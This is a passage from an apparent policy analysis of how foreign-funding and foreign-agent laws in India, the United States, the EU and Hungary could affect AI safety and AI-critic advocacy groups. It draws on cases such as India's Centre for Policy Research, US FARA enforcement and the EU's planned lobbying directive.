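Indian donors didn't fill the gap. On 30 June 2023 the tax department retroactively cancelled CPR's status as a charity, according to a digest of *PCIT v. Centre for Policy Research*. A CPR fellow told Rajpurohit that domestic donors were "developing cold feet". CPR later won some relief in court over its tax status, but in CPR's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2025) its president still described the tax case as a continuing struggle.

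The annual report gives a fairly good idea of what a think tank can do without foreign money:

| | 2021–22 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications, including newspaper articles | 662 | About 70 |
| Talks, workshops and seminars | 57 | Four or five events a month |

CPR's publications seem to have fallen by almost 90 percent between the two years, while the number of events barely changed. CPR may have counted publications differently in each year, and 565 of the earlier ones were news articles. Hosting a talk costs a think tank little, but research requires paid staff. CPR's largest programme, which studied public spending and services, became a separate organisation. Many of the remaining scholars worked unpaid, and one personally paid for a study of a small town.

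Some of CPR's money in 2024–25 came from the government's programme to clean up the Ganges, and the housing ministry invited three CPR scholars to join working groups. Parts of the government still valued CPR's research after the home ministry had accused it of harming the economy. This suggests that the home ministry objected to particular projects, but the sanction also affected research on housing, sanitation and air pollution.

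A small AI safety group with one American donor would be even more exposed than CPR, because it would have fewer Indian clients to fall back on and might lose all of its income at once.

### Policy groups with and without foreign money

Other policy groups have kept their foreign funding. The Centre for Civil Society's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) says the government renewed the think tank's registration for five years. The centre promotes classical liberal economics, so the government evidently doesn't refuse everyone who wants to change public policy. CUTS International, another policy group, declared foreign grants in its *FCRA Annual Returns for the financial year 2024-2025* (2025), including about Rs 23 lakh for work on the transition to low-carbon energy. An AI group that wrote technical papers and avoided protests and lawsuits would look more like these two than like CPR's environmental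 programme.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, relies on domestic donors, so the FCRA doesn't apply to its funding. An AI safety group could do the same only if enough Indians were willing to fund its work. Domestic funding doesn't protect a group from the tax authorities, as CPR discovered. Omidyar Network, a technology philanthropy that also funds work in Europe, has withdrawn from India, but its departure alone is not evidence that the FCRA was the cause.

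Some evidence suggests that research groups censor themselves. Verma and Ravichander, two independent consultants, wrote in July 2025 that research organisations were increasingly asking lawyers to check reports before publication. Some had replaced long commentaries with infographics, or turned newsletters into "thematic digests". The consultants name no organisations, so readers can't check the examples or tell how common they are. But both are broadly sympathetic to the FCRA, which makes their account more believable than if it came from opponents of the law.

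There is less evidence that the FCRA hinders AI research in particular. In *Regulating Foreign Influence*, an analysis for the Indian think tank IMPRI, Suthar (2026) warns that closer scrutiny may discourage international partnerships on AI governance, but she gives no example of a failed partnership or a grant that a group had to refuse. She also expects donors to turn to university collaborations and other arrangements outside traditional grants. A foreign foundation's grant to a university would still fall under the FCRA, however, because it is also a foreign contribution.

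For AI groups, delays, restrictions on overheads and the ban on passing on grants follow directly from the FCRA. People in the wider research sector have reported legal checks and softened publications. It is well documented that one think tank lost most of its staff, but this happened in a dispute over coal rather than AI.

### Accusations of foreign influence

The government accused CPR of improper accounting and of using foreign money against India's economic interests. A think tank can answer the first charge with receipts and contracts. The second is much harder to disprove, because it depends on whether one thinks a coal mine is good for India.

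On the day of the inspection at CPR, tax officials also visited the Legal Initiative for Forest and Environment, a group co-founded by the lawyer Ritwick Dutta, over allegations that it had used foreign funds to oppose Adani projects. CPR's lawyer, Arvind Datar, told the Delhi High Court that the think tank was being punished for "dissent", according to DW's *Is India stifling liberal think tanks?*. The opposition Congress party called the cancellation a "matter of shame", Dawn reported.

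In some older cases the government gave few reasons. In October 2016 it refused to renew the registration of the Indian Social Action Forum, a campaign group that later won a partial victory in the Supreme Court. In its email, the government said it would give reasons but wrote only "Your application for renewal is refused", according to Human Rights Watch (2016). A week later another group, the Hazards Centre, learned that it had lost its renewal because of a "field agency report", which it hadn't seen and so couldn't check for mistakes.

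The government was more specific about Lawyers Collective, run by the advocate Indira Jaising. It cancelled the group's registration in November 2016, citing discrepancies in its returns, according to Scroll's *Centre cancels Indira Jaising-backed NGO's Foreign Contribution Regulation Act licence*. Jaising denied the allegations and asked the government to publish its reports.

In June 2026 the Delhi High Court threw out a police case and a related financial-crime case against the news site NewsClick and its editor, Prabir Purkayastha. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *'Gross Abuse Of Law'* that, in the court's view, the company's foreign investment broke no law. The judge held that the police allegations, even if true, didn't amount to the alleged crimes of cheating and criminal breach of trust. NewsClick received investment rather than a grant or a research fee, but its experience suggests that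 operating as a company doesn't prevent years of litigation.

The tax authorities had more success against the Independent and Public Spirited Media Foundation, a trust that funds journalism. They had inspected it on the same day as CPR. In January 2026 a tax tribunal upheld the cancellation of its charitable registration because it had funded political content selectively and influenced editorial decisions, according to *Selective Funding of Political Content Justifies Cancellation of Section 12AB Registration* (Kumari, 2026). That reasoning doesn't depend on the donors' nationality. A foundation that funded only articles warning about AI might face a similar objection.

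The government denies that it is punishing its critics. Govind Mohan, the home secretary, told the parliamentary committee on the 2026 Bill that national security concerns prompted the proposed changes, according to Hindustan Times' *FCRA amendments not against any community, Centre tells House panel* (2026). By contrast, the journalist Puja Sen argues in The Caravan's *Guilt by Association* that the government wants a civil society that delivers services and asks no uncomfortable questions, and that rights-based and minority-run groups have suffered most.

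Sen is probably right that critics of the government run a higher risk, but most groups that lose their registration aren't prominent critics. In November 2016 the ministry said it had cancelled 11,319 licences because the holders hadn't applied for renewal, according to Human Rights Watch. Prominent critics also tend to have more foreign money and more complicated accounts for officials to question, so politics may not explain every well-known case.

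An AI safety group's risk would probably depend on what it asked for. Officials who accused CPR of using foreign money against coal mines could make a similar accusation against a group that opposed new data centres or wanted limits on Indian AI models. A group that asked American AI companies to report accidents to the Indian government would be harder to portray as an enemy of Indian industry.

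## Why are American critics of AI accused of serving foreign interests?

American critics of AI face two accusations that politicians often combine. One is that China is behind the opposition to data centres. The other is that effective altruist (EA) donors pay to make the public afraid of AI. There is some evidence that people working for Chinese authorities have posted against data centres, but very little that their posts influenced anyone. The evidence of heavy EA spending is much stronger, but most of that money is American.

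President Trump combined the two accusations in September 2026. He called both people who say AI will destroy the world and people who think data centres are bad for their neighbourhoods "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause", as Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*. Some people belong to both camps, such as Senator Bernie Sanders, who has held a panel on AI's "existential threat" and proposed a national moratorium on new data centres. But the camps often want different things. For example, requiring safety tests at OpenAI would not lower electricity bills for people who live near data centres.

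### China and the data centres

Much of the case against China comes from one report, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The institute, a think tank that promotes American computing infrastructure, blamed Chinese and Russian state media, non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, and the foundations of European billionaires. The report's author, Sam Lyman, used to advise Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*.

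In early June 2026, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI's director, Kash Patel, and to David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who co-chair the president's council of science advisers. They cited "evidence that strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI and asked for a briefing by 18 June, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op* (2026).

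On 10 June Cotton (2026), who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Justice Department for a full investigation and complained that it had charged nobody in Singham's network under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). In July, Gooden (2026) and five other House members made a similar request and also asked whether any groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register as foreign agents. Both letters rely heavily on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, so they add political weight but little new evidence.

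The best evidence of covert Chinese activity comes from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and comics that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, alongside links to genuine news stories. Most posts got little or no response, and OpenAI found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it had little reason to play down a campaign against them. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also described the campaign as apparently ineffective.

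Foreign influence operations often get little engagement. The influence researcher Renée DiResta's rule is that evidence of effort "is not Evidence of Impact". In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, she recalls six fake networks, three Chinese and three Iranian, that targeted the 2022 American midterms. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84 percent got no likes.

Chinese state media have openly blamed American data centres for rising electricity prices. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a video by the broadcaster CGTN and an article in China Daily, and finds them suspicious because China subsidises up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres. The contrast suggests a propaganda motive, but it doesn't show that Americans who complain about their bills got the idea from Chinese state media.

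### Singham's network

Singham is an American who sold his company and lives in Shanghai. He gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023, according to a Fox News figure cited by the Bitcoin Policy Institute. His wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded the anti-war group CodePink, which criticised Meta's data centres in Louisiana and Wyoming in January 2026. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups in Singham's network supplied roughly a quarter of CodePink's budget and closely followed Chinese government positions.

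Cotton went further and wrote that "various investigations" had found the Chinese government to be the network's "ultimate paymaster". The Bitcoin Policy Institute traces that phrase to a chargesheet that Delhi police filed against NewsClick, the Indian news site, and a chargesheet contains accusations rather than findings. The Delhi High Court ruled for NewsClick in June 2026, but that case concerned alleged cheating over foreign investment, so it doesn't settle the matter either. There is stronger public evidence that an American millionaire who shares Beijing's politics funds the network than that Beijing pays him.

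The network does take part in local fights. In *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, the Bitcoin Policy Institute counts 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which it considers the network's political arm. The institute links ten moratoria to these campaigns. But it had already counted at least 54 local moratoria by May, so most apparently passed without the party's help.

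The opposition also includes many people who are unlikely recruits for a Marxist network. Republicans lead 55 percent of data-centre opposition, according to TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment*. Utah's Senate president, J. Stuart Adams, has asked for a major project to be made considerably smaller, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*. The same article says the reports behind the House letter rely on funding ties, similar messages and "ideological alignment".

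### Swiss and British money

The largest sum in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report is the more than $2 billion that foreign-linked charities, including those of the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, have given to American advocacy groups. This money has no obvious connection to Beijing. By the institute's own figures, twelve groups that campaign against data centres received just over $39 million from foreign donors, mainly Swiss, British and Danish. That is about 2 percent of the total, if the two figures are comparable, though the institute claims that "a significant portion" now reaches such groups. The twelve groups also work on other things, so $39 million is probably too high an estimate of the foreign money behind their campaigns against data centres.

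The institute's clearest example is a $1.255 million grant from the Wyss Foundation in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. In December 2025 Americans for Financial Reform joined more than 230 organisations in a letter demanding a national moratorium, and Sanders introduced his bill 107 days later. The institute considers this speed a sign of coordination. But publicly asking for a law and finding a sympathetic senator is ordinary lobbying, and the foreign grant came before the letter.

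Americans for Public Trust, a group that tracks political money, has compiled a database of foreign funding for American non-profits. It covers more than $5 billion since 2002, according to *Watchdog Sounds Alarm On The Left's Massive Foreign Money Pipeline* (Kapper, 2026). The leading recipients that Kapper names are climate and progressive groups, such as the ClimateWorks Foundation ($582 million) and the Sixteen Thirty Fund ($305 million). A spokesperson for Sixteen Thirty called Americans for Public Trust "a right-wing organization bought and paid for by Leonard Leo", the conservative legal activist.

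Kapper mentions no AI safety group, which is surprising because Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) was also foreign money. FLI would rank above ClimateWorks if the gift were counted at its paper value of $665.8 million, and above Sixteen Thirty if it were counted at the roughly $500 million it raised in cash. The database may include the gift, or may omit it because American charities can withhold donors' names from their public tax returns. Either way, people looking for foreign money in American AI advocacy seem to have overlooked the largest example.

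### Helping China and working for it

On 14 September 2026 Trump posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that "the only one that is happy about it is China". According to Klippenstein, Sacks had complained in July that politicians were banning new data centres, saying "This is how you lose the AI race". Neither man alleged in these statements that China had paid anyone. A moratorium could help Chinese companies even if everyone who voted for it was concerned only about water use and noise.

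The same argument would clear many AI safety advocates, who support the limits on chip exports that Beijing opposes. The main link the accusers draw between China and AI safety is Sanders's April 2026 panel, which Cotton mentioned in his letter. Two of the four speakers were Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. But Zeng and Xue spoke publicly, under their own names and at a senator's invitation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute itself accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate over AI safety.

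### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks blamed effective altruist billionaires for distrust of AI, citing a poll and Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of their grants. In the poll, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. According to Roytburg, Sacks took the gap as proof that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion.

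The poll can't support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about AI. To support the claim, Sacks would need evidence that Americans became more worried where or when the donors spent more. Weiss-Blatt's map of who paid the advocates doesn't show what the public learned from them.

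Two groups on the right published longer attacks in 2026. The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of EA donors and people connected to Anthropic. Only $5.9 billion of the $43 billion has been spent, and the rest is pledges. Even the $5.9 billion probably includes a lot of spending on causes other than AI. The report attributes $3.9 billion in grants to Coefficient Giving, which also funds global health and committed only about $520 million to AI safety work in 2024 and 2025 combined.

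The Bull Moose Project names four donors, all of them American: Dustin Moskovitz, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried. Its main complaint is that they give almost exclusively to Democrats and oppose the administration's policies. It mentions China only at the end, as the country that would gain if bad policy slowed American AI.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) is mainly about censorship. The foundation argues that people who once policed disinformation on social media now want to oversee AI. One of its examples is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's posts and later advised an OpenAI grant programme. Another is METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its funding from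 the US government. The foundation has shown that some people moved from one field to the other, which is a reason to ask how they would treat political speech, but it has not shown foreign control. Much of the money it objects to comes from the US government.

Some officials have made effective altruism sound foreign without mentioning money. According to Forlini, the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in mid-September. The movement did begin with two philosophers at Oxford, but that is a poor reason to think everyone who read them works for Britain.

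| Money or activity | Who is behind it? | Foreign? | What do the accusers connect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that OpenAI banned | Probably a contractor for Chinese provincial governments | Yes | Opposition to data centres |
| Singham's network | An American living in Shanghai | By residence, not citizenship | Opposition to data centres and export controls |
| Wyss and Oak foundations | Swiss and British billionaires | Yes, but not Chinese | Opposition to data centres |
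| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna | No | Fear of AI catastrophe |
| Grants from Tallinn and Buterin | An Estonian and a Canadian | Yes, but not Chinese | Fear of AI catastrophe |

### Who has to register under FARA?

Under FARA, people have to register if they act for a foreign principal, do certain kinds of work for it in the United States and don't qualify for an exemption.

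A **foreign principal** can be a government or a private person outside the United States, but not an American citizen whose permanent home is in the United States. Singham could therefore be a foreign principal even though he is an American citizen. Under India's FCRA, by contrast, an Indian citizen who moves abroad doesn't become a foreign source.

An **agent** is someone who acts at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, with or without payment or a contract. "Request" is the vaguest of these terms. In a 1982 case about a group that raised money for Irish republicans, a federal appeals court said it meant something between a command and a plea.

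The agent must also do one of several kinds of work, such as public relations, fundraising, meeting officials on the principal's behalf, or **political activities**. These include anything meant to influence officials or any part of the American public on US policy, so a newspaper article or a rally could count.

Exemptions cover diplomats, ordinary trade, lawyers in court cases, and academic or scientific work, though not academic work that is also political. Lobbyists for private foreign clients are also exempt if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main American lobbying law. A Washington consultant who lobbied on AI for a Canadian foundation could probably use this exemption, as long as a foreign government wasn't the main beneficiary.

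The Justice Department plans to widen some exemptions that companies and law firms use, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). The changes may not help AI charities much.

Agents have ten days to register. They must disclose their contracts, income and spending, file updates every six months and label the material they distribute for the foreign principal. Someone who wilfully breaks the law can go to prison for up to five years. The Justice Department can also ask a court to order an agent to register.

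A separate criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 951, sets a maximum sentence of ten years for acting under the direction or control of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* (2026) explains that the law usually concerns spying or similar secret work and doesn't apply to agents of private foreigners. Prosecutors used it, for example, against Eileen Wang, the mayor of Arcadia, California, who agreed to plead guilty to acting for China, according to the Department of Justice's *Arcadia, California, Mayor Federally Charged*.

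### A grant from Tallinn or Buterin

Suppose Jaan Tallinn gives an American group $300,000 for its general costs, and the group campaigns for compulsory safety tests on AI models. Tallinn is an Estonian who lives abroad, so he could be a foreign principal. The campaign is clearly a political activity. But the group chose its own goals and would decide which senators to visit, so it isn't acting at Tallinn's request or under his control. When Congress narrowed the definition of an agent in 1966, a House committee explained that the recipient of a genuine subsidy doesn't have to register if the donor doesn't direct it.

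The answer could change if Tallinn asked the group to oppose a particular bill and it did so for him, whether he had given $300,000 or nothing. The hard cases are in between, where a donor might pay for a report on licences for AI companies, read the drafts and suggest which officials should receive it. A careful group would keep control of the conclusions and put that in the grant agreement.

Buterin's gift to FLI looks even safer, because FLI says he has no role in its decisions. Section 951 wouldn't apply to either donor, because neither is a government.

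FARA also covers people who take instructions from an organisation that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". Buterin's gift supplied most of FLI's wealth, so a consultancy that lobbied on FLI's instructions might appear to fit, and a hostile official could question it on that basis. But the consultancy would also have to be working for Buterin or in his interests, which would be hard to show if he had no say in the campaign.

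### The Justice Department's reminder

On 16 September 2026, two days after Trump's post about a conspiracy, the Justice Department published a press release on the penalties for unregistered foreign agents. Wiley, a Washington law firm, treated it as a general reminder and thought it might signal more enforcement soon. In the passage Wiley quotes, the department says that both FARA and section 951 apply when someone acts "as an agent of a foreign principal or foreign government". The department also mentions covert funding, false affiliations and attempts to "suborn sedition", and acknowledges the constitutional right to free speech.

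Klippenstein, an independent journalist, saw a threat to critics of AI. He emphasised the department's warnings that people could be criminally liable if they "further the propaganda or other goals of a foreign power", including at public demonstrations. He took the warnings to mean that protesters whose goals matched China's would have to notify the government or risk arrest.

That goes beyond the law, because someone who opposes a data centre for their own reasons isn't an agent of China, even if China welcomes their opposition. None of the passages that Klippenstein or Wiley quotes mentions AI, and Klippenstein admits that the department named no protests. His suspicion about the timing is still reasonable, because members of Congress had asked for FARA investigations over data centres that summer, and on 19 September Trump promised to use the existing criminal and civil justice system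 to look for "BAD" actors in AI. The release could easily frighten a protester who has broken no law.

The department had already stepped up criminal enforcement of FARA and then narrowed it. It brought only seven criminal FARA cases between 1966 and 2016, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General National Security Division Adam Hickey Delivers Remarks*. It has brought several dozen criminal charges under the act since then, according to Covington's *FARA* (2026). In 2025 Pam Bondi, then attorney general, limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951 to conduct that resembles traditional espionage by foreign governments, as Saul Ewing's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026) reports. Most of that year's public enforcement continued older cases, according to Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026).

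In September 2025 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, that made non-profits with close ties to foreign citizens or foundations a priority for enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), according to FARA.us' *FARA Enforcement Update 2025*. An AI safety group with a grant from Jaan Tallinn, who is Estonian, might fit that description. The memorandum can't change FARA's legal definition of an agent, only whom officials investigate.

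No AI critic appears to have faced a charge or a public demand to register since the release. The Department of Justice did announce a foreign-agent indictment in November, but prosecutors accuse the defendant, a Russian named Igor D'iu, of spying on a Silicon Valley technology and defence company (*Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia*, 2026). FARA officials can also write to groups privately, so there may be inquiries that are not publicly known.

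Singham is in more immediate trouble, but his case began before the release. By July, a New York grand jury was investigating him, first over FARA and then over taxes too, according to CBS News' *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated* (2026). That month a House committee also subpoenaed the People's Forum, a group he funds, for records of its donors and foreign contacts. Sundaram (2026), in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena*, says the group is best known locally for protests over immigration raids and the war in Gaza. Its director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the subpoena a "wholesale political attack on free speech". Even a successful FARA case against Singham's groups would be little evidence that an AI safety charity he doesn't fund serves foreign interests.

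### Public concern and the industry's own campaigns

Critics of AI often reply that the public agrees with them. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since officials began attacking EA. This makes the concern hard to dismiss as fringe, but it doesn't rebut the argument made by Sacks, who accepts that distrust is widespread and blames donors for it.

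The EA blogger Matthew Adelstein gave Roytburg a better reply. He said most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction. If EA donors had manufactured the public's fears, those fears would probably match the donors' more closely. The Politico poll weakens this argument a little, because many people now report a fear of extinction. They could have got it from EA-funded campaigns or from the heads of AI companies, who have given similar warnings.

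Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and support there for new ones fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026, according to polling that the Bitcoin Policy Institute cites. The institute attributes the fall to the campaign against data centres, but Virginians' experience of living near them may also have contributed.

Another reply is that the accusers also have wealthy backers. Attacks on AI safety groups grew after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September over fears that AI could escape human control (described in the Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*). In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the criticism that followed. The article appeared in Model Republic, a publication linked to the Midas Project,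 which campaigns against misconduct by AI companies. Johnston concedes that the safety side also has many well-funded groups that deserve scepticism.

Model Republic later published more specific evidence in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably received money to share articles that favoured the industry. Some articles attacked "AI doomers", and others defended chip sales to China. Most of the posts disclosed no payment. One that did named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. This shows that somebody was paying for at least part of the criticism, though surely many people who dislike EA are not paid to criticise it.

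Some of the support for the AI industry was foreign. In November 2026 Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced a network of fake accounts to an Israeli influence operation. The accounts published thousands of posts promoting Nvidia and opposing limits on chip exports. Everyone who agreed with those posts would be under suspicion by the standard that some Republicans apply to data-centre protesters.

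## How would other countries' laws treat a foreign grant for AI advocacy?

Suppose a private American foundation gives a non-profit €300,000 towards its general costs. The non-profit meets ministers and publishes papers on AI rules. It chooses its own positions, and no government is involved in the grant. Britain and Canada wouldn't make the group register because of this money, and neither would the directive the EU is negotiating. Australia probably wouldn't either. In Georgia, China and India, the group would need official approval to accept the grant.

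### The EU's planned directive

The EU Transparency Register covers groups that lobby EU institutions, whoever pays them. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) would add registers in every member state for people who lobby on behalf of governments outside the EU. Member states have to write a directive's rules into their own laws.

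Three definitions in the Commission's text, which appears in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*, decide who has to register:

- An **interest representation activity** is anything done to influence policy, legislation or public decisions in the EU. Meetings, position papers, opinion polls and open letters can all qualify, as can research carried out for that purpose.
- An **interest representation service** is an activity of this kind that people normally provide for payment.
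- A **third country entity** is a government or public authority outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). It can also be a company, charity or other body whose actions "can be attributed" to such a government.

The non-profit's meetings and papers clearly fit the first definition. But its funder is a private foundation that acts for itself, so the group isn't working for a third country entity and doesn't have to register.

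The grant could be treated differently if the American government were behind it. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on Transparency of Interest Representation* (2025), a compromise text from June 2025, officials should decide case by case whether a private body's actions can be attributed to a government. They would consider whether the government controls the body, for example through ownership or contracts, or gave it instructions. If the State Department told the foundation to pay for a campaign against the AI Act, the foundation might count as a third country entity.

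According to the same text, even money that comes directly from a government isn't payment for lobbying if it contributes to a group's core funding and the group would have received it whether or not it lobbied. The British government's AI Security Institute is a third-country authority because Britain has left the EU. A Brussels think tank could take a general research grant from the institute without registering, but it would have to register if the institute paid it to persuade the Commission to copy a British safety test.

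The Council of the EU also excluded activities that serve a foreign government's interests but have no link to that government. For example, a European who opposed a new data centre independently of the Chinese government would not count as its lobbyist, even if the opposition suited China.

Under the Commission's version, a group covered by the directive would have to register by the time it started lobbying. It would have to declare which countries it worked for and how much they paid, and the public would see the amounts as ranges. It would have to keep its contracts and important correspondence for four years. It would also get a European registration number to give to the officials it contacted. A lobbyist based outside the EU would need a legal representative inside it, who could be liable for the lobbyist's breaches.

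The Commission capped fines at 1 percent of an organisation's annual budget or worldwide turnover, and at €1,000 for individuals. For a think tank with The Future Society's 2023 budget, the maximum fine would have been about €20,000.

### Why NGOs fear it anyway

Many NGOs oppose the directive even if it leaves private grants alone. Civil Society Europe's *Defence of Democracy Package* (2024) sets out their case on behalf of a coalition that includes Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby. The coalition supports transparency but objects to a special register for lobbying linked to foreign countries. The Good Lobby does care about foreign funding, and later publicised the American money in Brussels think tanks.

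They mainly fear stigma. The directive would require registers to present their contents neutrally, but it could not make a newspaper or a hostile politician do the same. A group could file an accurate entry about one contract and then see its name on a published list of "foreign agents".

The coalition also doubts that the directive would catch the people it is meant for. The coalition mentions Qatargate, the scandal over alleged bribes to members of the European Parliament, and Voice of Europe, a news site accused of spreading Russian influence. People who hide their links to a government are unlikely to register them. The coalition thinks the judiciary and intelligence services are better placed to expose such people. It adds that some efforts to undermine democracy come from inside the EU, citing the think tanks and media that Viktor Orbán's Hungarian government supported in Brussels.

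This objection is right about bribery, but it applies to every lobbying register. A register can still help reveal legal influence that is hard to see, and it makes concealment itself a breach, which may be easier to prove than bribery.

Some of the coalition's practical examples are more persuasive. A consultant might refuse to work for a registered group to avoid having to register too. Human rights groups in Northern Ireland often receive British government money and work on both sides of the Irish border, so the directive could make ordinary cross-border work look like foreign lobbying.

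An AI safety group with private donors would be more likely to have trouble with the definition than with the register. Attribution depends on the vague test of "all relevant circumstances". Under the Commission's text, a supervisory authority with "reliable information" that a group should have registered can ask it for evidence, and the group has ten working days to reply. A small think tank whose American donor also had US government contracts might have to spend those ten days proving that it wasn't working for the US government. It could challenge the request in court.

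Quaritsch (2025), in a policy brief for the Jacques Delors Centre in Berlin, describes how these fears divided the European Parliament's centrist parties. The centre-right European People's Party, supported by the liberal Renew group, sided with the Commission, while the Greens and the Left backed the Social Democrats. The two sides disagreed about whether countries could add stricter rules, what penalties to allow and whom the rules should cover.

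Parliament adopted its position in November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025). It renamed the foreign party a "third country sponsor". It wanted authorities to warn a group before punishing it, but also wanted to let countries suspend or withdraw the registration of serious or repeat offenders. Its lead negotiator had earlier decided not to ask groups to disclose funding unrelated to the lobbying, according to Parliament's history of the file.

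National governments agreed their position on the directive on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the governments kept the directive limited to lobbying for non-EU countries but dropped the maximum penalties. Each country could set its own penalties, as long as they were "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The country whose officials the lobbyist approached would enforce the rules. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so as of December 2026 nobody has to register under the directive.

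Parliament and the Council have both dropped a Commission safeguard that would have forbidden countries to add stricter rules of their own for the activities that the directive covers. Both would allow such rules, although the Council's conditions include a ban on arbitrary restrictions aimed at particular groups. The change makes little direct difference to groups with American donors. Every version of the directive excluded private grants, so the Commission's safeguard wouldn't have stopped a country from passing a separate law about them. A 2020 judgment gives these groups better protection than the safeguard would have.

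### The judgment against Hungary

A 2017 Hungarian law required any non-profit that received more than 7.2 million forints (about €20,000) from abroad in a year to register with a court as an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad". The group had to name every donor who gave at least 500,000 forints (about €1,400), and the amounts went into a public database. It also had to display the designation on its website and in all its publications. A group that refused could face penalties up to dissolution.

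The law covered private donations whether or not they were linked to lobbying. The €300,000 grant would have been fifteen times the threshold, so the non-profit would have had to put the label on its AI papers whether or not the foundation had read them.

The Commission sued, and the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary on 18 June 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-78/18* (2020) summarises the reasoning, which starts with the free movement of capital rather than free speech. EU law protects that freedom, and a donation from abroad is a movement of capital. Unusually, the freedom also covers capital from outside the EU, so it protects a grant from California as well as one from Berlin.

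The judges found that the law restricted that freedom because it treated foreign donations differently from Hungarian ones without any objective reason. The registration, the label and the publication of donors' names could create distrust of the groups and deter people from giving. The Commission didn't have to prove that donations had fallen, since the judges could see the likely effect from the law's text.

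The Court accepted that transparency, which was Hungary's stated aim, can still justify such a restriction. Some civil-society groups have a lot of influence over public life, and the public may have a legitimate interest in who funds them, especially if the money comes from outside the EU. But Hungary had applied the same duties to every foreign-funded group above the threshold, so an animal shelter would have needed the label as much as a think tank that drafted amendments for ministers.

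Hungary also defended the law on public security grounds. The Court required a "genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat" for that defence, but Hungary had presumed that foreign money was suspect without showing such a threat. The Court also found that the law violated the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of association in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The judgment leaves governments more freedom than NGOs sometimes suggest. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) notes that the Court would let a country restrict money from outside the EU more heavily than money from other member states. A government could therefore try a narrower law that covered only groups with real political influence and large non-EU donors. An AI safety group that regularly met ministers and depended on American grants might well fall under it. The government would still have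 to justify each duty it imposed, and a stigmatising label would be especially hard to defend.

An easier option is to ignore whether the money comes from abroad. Germany's lobbying register requires the Future of Life Institute (FLI) to disclose its large donors because it lobbies, and would require the same of a German charity that lobbied. Hungary moved partly in this direction in 2021, when it repealed the 2017 law and told its State Audit Office to audit larger non-profits instead.

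The NGO coalition thinks the EU's directive conflicts with the 2020 judgment, because a separate register would again treat foreign money as suspect. The Commission replies that it proposes no label, ban or prior approval. The Commission has the better argument, because the directive makes a group register if it lobbies for a foreign government, whereas Hungary's law made a group register if it had received a foreign donation.

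### Hungary's sovereignty office and Slovakia's NGO law

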